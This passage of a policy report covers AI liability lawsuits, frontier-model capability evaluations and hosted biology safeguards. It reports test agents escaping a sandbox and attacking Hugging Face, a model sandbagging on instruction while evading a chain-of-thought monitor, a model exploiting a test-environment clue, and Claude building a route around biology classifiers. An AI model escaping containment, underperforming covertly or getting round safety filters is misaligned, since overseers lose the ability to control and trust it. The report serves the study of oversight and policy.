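State attorneys general have more latitude because consumer law lets them sue over misleading claims or unfair practices before an attack occurs. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the complaint combines consumer law with negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance. The case bears directly on misuse because Florida alleges that OpenAI's misrepresentations aided mass shooters. The family of a victim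 of the 2025 Florida State University shooting has sued the company separately. If courts reject claims about a single gunman, a claim about a failed weapons plot would have little chance of succeeding.

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, concerns a malfunction rather than misuse. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to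 investigators but had disclosed only 27 publicly. A company spokesperson replied that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The case rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine about interference with rights shared by a whole community. A court would have to decide whether unsafe testing can be a public nuisance when it directly harmed only a few organisations. American courts disagree about how far the doctrine extends. A California appeals court applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint, while Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it to an opioid maker. The court would also have to decide whether OpenAI's public assurances about safety were specific enough to mislead anyone.

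A win for California would establish that a developer can be held liable for careless testing even if no catastrophe has happened. It would not settle who is liable when a user chooses to do harm, because OpenAI's own agents caused the damage in this case and no outside criminal was involved. The penalty is hard to predict because the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. Counting each of 80 incidents would come to $200,000 per defendant, while counting each of a million misled customers would come to $2.5 billion. An order to change its testing could matter more to OpenAI than the money.

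Four days earlier, several advocacy groups had also sued under the same consumer law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private plaintiffs have more to prove than the attorney general because they must show that they themselves lost money or property.

Even a perfect liability system would give companies too little reason to prevent catastrophes. No company can compensate the victims of a pandemic, and once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, any further damages cost its owners nothing. This is the usual argument for also imposing duties in advance.

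### Congress and the states

Congress has considered replacing the state rules with national ones. In June 2026, a bipartisan group of House members released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill would require companies with over $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks much like California's and make them liable for up to $1 million a day for violations. For three years, it would also override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. States could still regulate how people use or deploy the models, and state attorneys general would help enforce the federal standards.

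A draft under negotiation between senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar went further, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. This draft would override state laws too. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and by the end of that month the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Neither draft had become law by early December.

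The federal government currently relies on companies' cooperation. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for companies to let the government examine models before release. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The strongest argument for a single national rule is that a state can at most keep a model out of its own market, while the federal government could stop its release across the country. Federal agencies also have the classified intelligence and weapons laboratories needed to judge whether a model would really help someone build a weapon. A single rule would also spare developers the cost of complying with many different laws. That cost is modest now because the three states wrote nearly identical laws, but the next state could write a very different one. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts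 Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, though voters in the other 47 states had no say in it.

Defenders of state rules can point out that the states have acted while Congress has not. States can also try rules that might fail. Illinois adopted the mandatory outside audits that lawmakers had dropped from the California and New York bills, so Congress will be able to see how they work. State enforcement is also a second layer. If a federal agency loses staff, or a president tells it to go easy on a favoured company, California's attorney general can still sue. Preemption would remove that backup, so one regulator's failure would affect the whole country. Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained to Roll Call that the House draft would turn the current floor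 on state legislation into a federal ceiling.

In September 2026, 25 attorneys general asked Congress for a compromise in which federal oversight of safety testing would be mandatory and states could still enact stricter laws. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) lists the request among the office's announcements. The compromise would keep state law as a backup, though companies would still face different rules in different states.

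If Congress insists on preempting state laws, the value of preemption depends on what the states get in return. The House draft would mostly replace state disclosure rules with federal ones that carry bigger fines, which is a small gain for the loss of independent enforcement. A power to block dangerous models, which no state has, is worth more. But it would help only if the agency in charge had good tests and was willing to use the power against a large American company.

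### Where legal duties run out

None of the three state laws prohibits a company from releasing a dangerous model. A large developer has to set thresholds, assess its models, publish the results and keep its promises, but it chooses both the thresholds and the promises. A company that follows a weak framework therefore complies. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is reasonable, since a legislature that had fixed specific safeguards in 2023 would probably have picked the wrong ones. Public promises also give regulators something to enforce, and the ban on false statements makes it risky for a company to make promises it doesn't intend to keep.

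Someone still has to check whether developers comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement of California's law will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Companies may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. From 2028, the Illinois audits should help with both problems.

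Most small developers fall outside all three state laws, which don't cover models that took less than 10^26 operations to train, however dangerous those models are. Training methods also keep getting more efficient. California's legislature acknowledged in the statute that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and it ordered a yearly review of the definitions, with the first due by January 1, 2027. The laws also cover only foundation models, so they leave out most specialised biological design tools, whatever their size. Bills on DNA screening would put duties on the sellers of genetic material, which would catch some users of such tools.

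State laws can apply to foreign developers. California's definition of a frontier developer has no nationality requirement, and New York's law applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state. A foreign company with American customers or offices risks losing business or assets if it doesn't comply. But a laboratory abroad that posts its weights online and has no assets in the United States can ignore a judgment from a New York court, and people in New York can still download the model.

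Some attackers will also ignore the law. Extortionists may weigh the risk of prison, but when punishment does not deter people, criminal law helps only by letting police arrest them before they attack. To do that, police need a tip. An AI company may be the first to see the plot, in a user's conversations, but the state frontier laws generally don't require it to call the police until somebody has been hurt.

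## Evaluation: testing what models can do

Under the three American state laws on frontier AI, large developers have to assess their models but can choose how. The laws' effect therefore depends on how good the companies' tests are and what the companies do with the results. A test protects people only if someone acts on the result, for example by withholding the model or adding safeguards.

### From a threat to a decision

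Evaluators usually start with a threat model, an account of who might cause what harm and where AI would help them. They set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or should not be released. Then they test the model and compare the results with a baseline, such as the scores of human experts or the progress of people who have only the internet. The AI company judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and decides how to respond.

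OpenAI went through these steps with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to the model's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI believes that novices who want a biological weapon mainly lack practical laboratory skills, including tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat, and its "Critical" threshold if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or can do all the engineering without human intervention. Astra passed OpenAI's mark on three of the four tests for High and none of the four for Critical. OpenAI treated it as High and kept the matching safeguards, but said that laboratory trials might later change that conclusion.

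OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Before the release, OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out this level of ability. It tightened the isolation and monitoring of its internal models, and it restarted a large paused training run on August 28 only after new security requirements were in place.

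Most companies promise less than this in writing. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria included firm if-then rules requiring a company to pause if a model reaches a given level of risk and its protections haven't reached a given level too. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" where a company might have to stop. Several measured risk relative to competitors, so companies could lower their standards together without breaking a promise. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework.

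Anthropic has since moved away from yes-or-no thresholds. Its February 2026 policy puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of part of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. This approach may fit the evidence better, because danger rarely begins at one exact level of ability, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company has kept its commitments.

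### Expert question sets

The quickest way to test a model is to ask it difficult questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions written by virologists. Each describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one, so random guessing would get at most about one in 16 questions right. The 36 virology experts who took the test averaged 22%. OpenAI uses 31%, roughly the score of an expert in the top fifth, as its mark for High.

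| OpenAI's tests for the High threshold | Questions | Expert mark | Astra's score | Astra's score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 156 | 36% | 48% | 63% |

The last column matters because Astra refuses some of the questions. It might have answered those correctly, so OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get an upper bound. On the tacit knowledge test, where Astra refused about 16 of the 60 questions, whether it passed depended on how refusals were counted. SecureBio leaves refused questions out instead. In SecureBio's own run of the virology test, Astra scored 57.8%, the highest score SecureBio had seen. But on SecureBio's test of knowledge that only a few specialists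 have, Astra scored 62%, below the 68% of OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Question sets are cheap, and testers can give the same one to every model. But the sets become less useful as models improve. OpenAI may retire two of the four tests above because scores are nearing the point where they no longer show which strong models are better. The expert marks are also rough, since one is based on 12 scientists and OpenAI set the marks for Critical partly by surveying 14 experts. Models can also exploit clues in the test setup. In a protein test that OpenAI has now dropped, some versions of the model inferred from the phrase "single_true" in the test's computer environment that each problem had exactly one right answer.

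The larger problem is that a high score measures only the model's knowledge. Somebody planning an attack would also have to get that knowledge out of the model, recognise the mistakes and use the rest.

### Planning exercises

In 2024, RAND published the best-known early study of how AI affects attack planning. Twelve teams of three people each planned a biological attack in a fictional scenario, with up to 80 hours per person over seven weeks. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two chatbots. Experts graded the plans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without AI. None of the plans was good enough to work. With so few teams, though, the study could have detected only a very large effect, and the chatbots' ordinary refusals hindered the participants.

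The review also covers a 2024 OpenAI study in which 100 people answered questions about creating biological threats. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better than those with only the internet, but the difference was again too small to be significant.

In trials reported in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts gave the second group's plans much higher marks and found fewer errors that would have made them fail. Anthropic attributed the difference from RAND's earlier result to better models.

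Participants can score higher with a model's help and still not produce a workable plan. When Anthropic ran a similar trial with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, no participant wrote a plan that graders judged both credible to carry out and greatly improved by the model, according to *CB Threat Models*, another unofficial summary.

### Trials in the laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, recounts that this left open whether such a model could help a novice do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

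In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) brought 153 people with very little laboratory experience to a facility in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

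Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). In one core task, growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

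The trial was large for its kind but too small to reliably detect an effect on a task this hard. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. Earlier trials were smaller. Anthropic's 2024 pilot had eight participants and found no uplift, though everyone, including those with only the internet, did surprisingly well on its fairly basic tasks.

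Cyber evaluators have an easier job, because a model can attack a copy of real software and either break in or fail. One public benchmark that OpenAI used contains 41 known flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra got full marks, but partly from memory. On one task, it failed to exploit the intended flaw, then remembered a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which comes much closer to a real attack than answering a virology quiz does.

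### Tests of safeguards

Evaluators run most capability tests with the provider's filters off, to measure what the model can do without them. In other tests, they leave the filters on to measure how well they work. *BioTIER* (2026) is a benchmark of harmless, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts, and a good model should answer the harmless ones and refuse the high-risk ones. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model answered 99% of the harmless prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%. SecureBio ran this test after OpenAI released the model to a limited set of trusted organisations.

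The same report says that a version of the model with no trained refusals found a way past some of the software that screens DNA orders. The method would be inconvenient for a real attacker, and the version meant for release refused the task. Much of the protection therefore comes from the refusals, so a thief who stole the unrestricted version would have this ability without them.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether people can monitor Astra. OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The institute found that Astra followed an instruction about the content of this reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with that much control could leave out incriminating thoughts. But the institute ran out of time to finish testing Astra as an agent, and it made no claim about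 whether the model would evade monitors in practice.

### Why the results conflict

In the same month that Hong and colleagues published their trial, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Both teams studied novices using models of the same generation, but Zhang and colleagues' 57 participants worked entirely on a computer. The models alone often outscored the people using them, so a participant could have gained a lot by copying out a model's answer, which a novice can't do with the result of a laboratory experiment. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and the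 participants were too inexperienced to notice.

In OpenAI's 2024 study, access to GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, although neither gain was statistically significant. Nobody appears to have published a controlled laboratory trial with experts. This is a serious gap because trials with novices may not show how much AI helps small trained groups, who arguably benefit most.

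The choice of baseline can make the same model look dangerous or harmless. Most trials compare AI with the internet. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection instead compared its new model with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus, with no laboratory work and too few people for a statistically significant result. This baseline is useful to a company that wants to know what its own release would add. But if every developer uses it, risk can build up without any single release looking important. If ten successive models each raised an attacker's chance of success by a tenth, together they would multiply it by about 2.6.

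Results also depend on how hard the testers try to draw out what a model can do. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture to it, although a photograph of a failing experiment can be more useful than a novice's description. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped. OpenAI describes its scores as a lower bound, since better prompting, extra training or longer runs might reveal more capability.

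A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

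Finally, the most realistic tests take the longest. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out six months later. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks of the trial. By contrast, SecureBio had about a week in April 2026 to test GPT-5.5 before its release. Companies can get quick results before they launch a model, but more realistic results come after they have replaced it.

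### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

People who find the evidence of biological uplift weak can point to the largest laboratory trial, in which AI made no significant difference to the main result. The trial also gives some reason to distrust intuition. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict its outcome. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 12% success without AI and 27% with it, a large effect that did not appear. During the trial, participants without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it grew less convinced that it did. Both groups found YouTube more useful than any single model. Meanwhile, strict safeguards certainly hinder honest biologists.

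Supporters of earlier action reply that the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect and tested old models. In 2025 Anthropic added stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent while admitting that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic describes an AI-assisted biological attack as a low-probability, high-impact scenario and acknowledges that its own staff disagree about the size of the risk. The argument for precaution is that the harm could be severe if the sceptics are wrong, and that the clearest proof of uplift would be a successful attack, which would come too late for precautions.

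Part of the disagreement is about whether a lack of laboratory skill will keep holding novices back as models improve. If most of that skill comes only with practice, better written answers will make little difference. But if models learn to guide people through their mistakes, perhaps by watching them work, the gap between written and practical results could close quickly. The existing trials can't settle this, and repeating the 2025 trial with current models and some experienced participants would be far more useful than another question set.

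Which precautions make sense in the meantime depends on how burdensome they are and whether they can be undone. A company can later loosen a filter that proves unnecessary, but it cannot take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. There is strong evidence that AI improves novices' written work but weak evidence that it improves their laboratory results, and this evidence doesn't show that a chatbot can enable a novice to make a weapon. It justifies filters on hosted models and caution about releasing weights, but it would be a poor basis for a broad ban on useful biological research.

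### Who tests, and what goes untested

European and American state laws require developers to test their models, while testing by the US government is voluntary. The government's testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by October 2026, when NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The UK institute also depends on companies for access to their unreleased models.

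Voluntary cooperation can still affect how a model is released. OpenAI showed the US government its plans for GPT-5.6 before the launch in June 2026 and, at the government's request, first released the model to a small group of trusted partners. Officials would not have had the chance to make such a request of a company that chose not to share its plans.

For an open-weight model, a government test may come too late to affect the release. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed on July 8. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of a leading American model from about six months earlier, and its cyber skills were similar to those of one from about four months earlier. Its safeguards were mixed. Such findings can help defenders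 prepare for what attackers may soon be able to do, but the model had already been available to download for three weeks. Testers also examine the version the developer released, but users can alter their own copies.

Many other systems get no independent test. Small developers mostly fall outside the legal duties, and so do most biological design tools, even though some of these tools could help an expert more than a chatbot would. Tests can also miss capabilities that a model gains after passing, since users may connect it to new tools or find better ways to prompt it.

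When companies do test, outsiders need details to judge the results. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with a common reporting standard. Even these reports left some things out. Government guidance is at an early stage. NIST acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. In November 2026, it published a separate draft on measuring uplift, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence. It is taking comments on that draft until February 22, 2027.

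## Hosted safeguards: what a provider can block and see

If tests suggest that a model could help someone build a weapon, the developer can still offer it to the public as a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers. It can then rely on filters, records and account bans to limit misuse.

### One request, from login to ban

A virologist might ask a hosted model to help plan an experiment on how a virus adapts to a new host. The results could help health agencies recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but they could also help someone create a dangerous strain.

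Before a user's question reaches the model, the provider already has an email address, usually a payment method, and a network address that suggests a location. Anthropic uses such information to block people in countries it does not serve. But this information is tied to the account, which someone else may be using. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who ran attacks for about three weeks with a stolen access key, and a reseller whose account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. When a business builds its own product on a hosted model, the provider may likewise know the business but not the person typing.

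The model is trained to refuse some requests, but it can judge them only from the conversation and any files and instructions that came with it. It can't check, for example, whether a user who claims to be a virologist is one. Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but refused less consistently when the developer split the work into smaller tasks.

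Classifiers then check the request, the answer or both. Because a classifier is a separate program, wording that gets round the model's training may still trigger it. Bengio and colleagues note that monitoring can also cover the model's internal computations. Anthropic builds its biology classifier by writing rules about what to block, creating training examples from the rules and training a smaller AI model on those examples. When the classifier flagged a request to Claude Fable 5, the system sent it to the less capable Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The virologist would still get an answer, but a weaker one.

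A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss a plan spread over many. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A user asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from an ordinary security worker. If the provider keeps records, automated systems can link the two questions, and also link accounts that seem to belong to the same group.

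Human investigators can combine the conversations with payment details, network data and any institution the user has mentioned. This gives them more information than any filter has, but they see only what happens on their own service. For example, Anthropic investigated a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The group test-fired one and returned to Claude within hours to ask why it had apparently failed. Anthropic might never have learned of the test if it had succeeded.

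The provider can then ban the accounts and warn other companies or the authorities. A ban doesn't take back what people have already learned or built. The group in Yemen had made a simulation toolkit that works without Claude, and a surveillance system that a consultant built for Mali's intelligence service still runs on local models. Warning other AI companies helps because a banned user can move to another provider. The authorities may be able to find out things a company can't, such as what a laboratory has been buying.

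### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a million people ask a hosted model about biology each month, and 20 of them want to make a weapon. Suppose also that a very good classifier flags 95% of those 20 and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 19 would-be attackers and about 10,000 innocent people, so about 1 in 527 flagged people would be an attacker.

The general formula is

P(attacker, given a flag) = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

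where b is the share of users who are attackers, s is the share of attackers that the classifier flags, and f is the share of innocent people that it flags. Because b is tiny, catching more attackers barely changes the result. Even if the classifier flagged all 20, only 1 flagged person in 501 would be an attacker. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% would help far more, but it would still leave about 53 innocent people for every attacker. If one user in 100 were an attacker, which might be realistic for fraud, the original classifier would be right about half the time.

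False alarms also fall unevenly on innocent people. A student who asks how cells divide is unlikely to set one off, while a vaccine researcher who grows dangerous viruses may do so every day. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of requests and its errors are independent, a scientist who sends 200 requests a month has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm that month. In practice the errors are probably correlated, with the same few virologists and toxicologists stopped repeatedly.

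The provider's response has to suit these odds. Sending 10,000 innocent people to a weaker model is annoying but tolerable, whereas banning them or reporting them to the police would be outrageous. If staff spent 20 minutes reviewing each flag, they would need about 3,300 hours a month, the work of roughly 21 full-time employees. A second automatic check could narrow the list first. If it again caught 95% of attackers and wrongly flagged 1% of innocent people, about 18 attackers and 100 innocent people would remain, and one person could review them in about a week. But the second check would have to use different evidence, such as the account's history, or it would mostly flag the same virologists.

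When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it chose to block almost all biology questions and accept a very large number of false alarms. It said the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. In August 2026 it narrowed the rules, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. This mostly helped patients, students and clinicians. Fable 5 still did not handle virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional biologists could not use it for much of their work.

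### Five biological cases

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. All of the scientists had bypassed its regional restrictions. The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries and did not claim that the scientists intended harm.

| Research | What the classifiers stopped | Model | Help from Claude |
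|---|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | The grant application, but not later editing | Not named | Editing of later research documents |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Use of the stronger models | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Study planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks |
| How orthopoxviruses, the smallpox family, evade immunity | Nothing | Opus 5 | A complete grant application in about an hour |
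| Venom toxins, mainly as a source of medicines | Very little, by design | Not named | A catalogue of toxins and software to optimise them |
| Redesigned toxins for a national research programme | Very little, by design | Not named | Computational design and progress reports |

The chikungunya case began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The work was planned for a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude and hid their conversations through a service that kept no records. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities.

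The operator also changed the platform to send sensitive biology requests to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator had presented the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The classifier worked as Anthropic intended, but the research continued.

In the bird flu case, the researcher turned to older models with looser safeguards because of the classifiers on the stronger models. Anthropic described the older models' help as mainly clerical. That seems to understate it a little, since Anthropic's own account includes study design, but tests in 2025 found that models of that generation fell well short of giving a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous research.

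The orthopoxvirus case is more troubling because it involved a strong model. Claude Opus 5 supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the doses and the statistical plan. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, which is one reason the classifiers allowed the work, but knowing how a gene helps a virus evade immunity is also useful to someone who wants to strengthen one. Opus 5 was also the model that answered when Fable 5's classifier blocked a biology question, so sending a scientist to the weaker model can still give them a lot of help.

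In the two toxin cases, the classifiers worked as intended. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, but the users here were experts studying new compounds that could become medicines. The company concluded that a classifier alone cannot tell good intentions from bad in such work.

None of the five cases shows that a state was building a weapon, as Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, pointed out in comments published in Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026). He noted that the pathogens all occur naturally somewhere and threaten public health, and that armed forces, including the American military, study diseases that could infect their troops. To judge whether the research belonged to a weapons programme, he would want to know about the scientists' publications, their institutions, their funding and any other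 evidence that their country had such a programme.

In Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, took a much darker view of the same cases, calling them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon.

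Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better. Anyone who uses Claude from a blocked country has to hide their location, whether they are developing a weapon or a vaccine, so the scientists' secrecy is weak evidence that they were developing a weapon. The researcher in the last case also told Claude to be vague in progress reports about the identities of a toxin and viral proteins, which the regional block doesn't explain. That deserves more investigation, though scientists keep unpublished work secret for ordinary reasons too. When Anthropic checked 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

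Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave Anthropic credit for catching the attempts and publishing them, but pointed out that it did so voluntarily. Gounder adds that no American law required the company to build the classifier or issue the report. California's law mainly holds developers to their own promises, so it would put little pressure on a company that never promised to look for this kind of misuse to start looking, and such a company might even gain customers by refusing less.

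### Trusted access

Trusted access lets a provider consider who is asking as well as what they ask for, and give verified users capabilities that it withholds from the public. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos through separate programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity.

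Mythos still has filters. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, about the previous version, explains that life scientists in the programme get safeguards suited to professional research, while all other safeguards stay in place. Similarly, in cybersecurity, the public could use Fable 5.1 to find software flaws, but its safeguards redirected requests to write programs that exploit them.

OpenAI has a separate family of biology models, GPT-Rosalind, with two levels of access. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes Discovery, for everyday tasks such as reading literature and planning experiments, and Research, for frontier work with the newest model. An organisation approved for Discovery needs a further review to get Research. Discovery users get stricter monitoring, presumably because OpenAI has checked them less thoroughly.

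Organisations that want fewer restrictions on OpenAI's ordinary models can use another scheme. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. OpenAI also asks them to confirm that they have controls against misuse by their own staff and a named person overseeing access. They must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours.

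According to *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), Google DeepMind gives trusted researchers its latest systems for work on vaccines and other countermeasures. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that this counts as a "low-risk" restricted release under Google's safety framework. Whether the risk is low depends on how well Google vets the researchers.

Verification can remove false alarms that a better classifier may not be able to. In the invented example, suppose the provider can verify that 6,000 of the 10,000 wrongly flagged people are professionals. They can then continue their work, and staff have 4,000 false alarms left to handle. But an attacker who passes verification gets the strongest model with the fewest filters.

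Some attackers would pass the vetting for trusted access, so providers still need to monitor users after approving them. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although he died before he could be tried. His identity, employer and research purpose would all have counted strongly in his favour on an application. A state can also provide real laboratories and job titles, and its scientists may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

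It also leaves out many honest people. OpenAI's academic route to GPT-Rosalind accepts only laboratories at American universities. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, though it said it was working with the US government to include more organisations in the US and abroad. A small laboratory in Kenya may be closer to the next outbreak than one in Boston, but it is less likely to have a security manager or a contract with an AI company.

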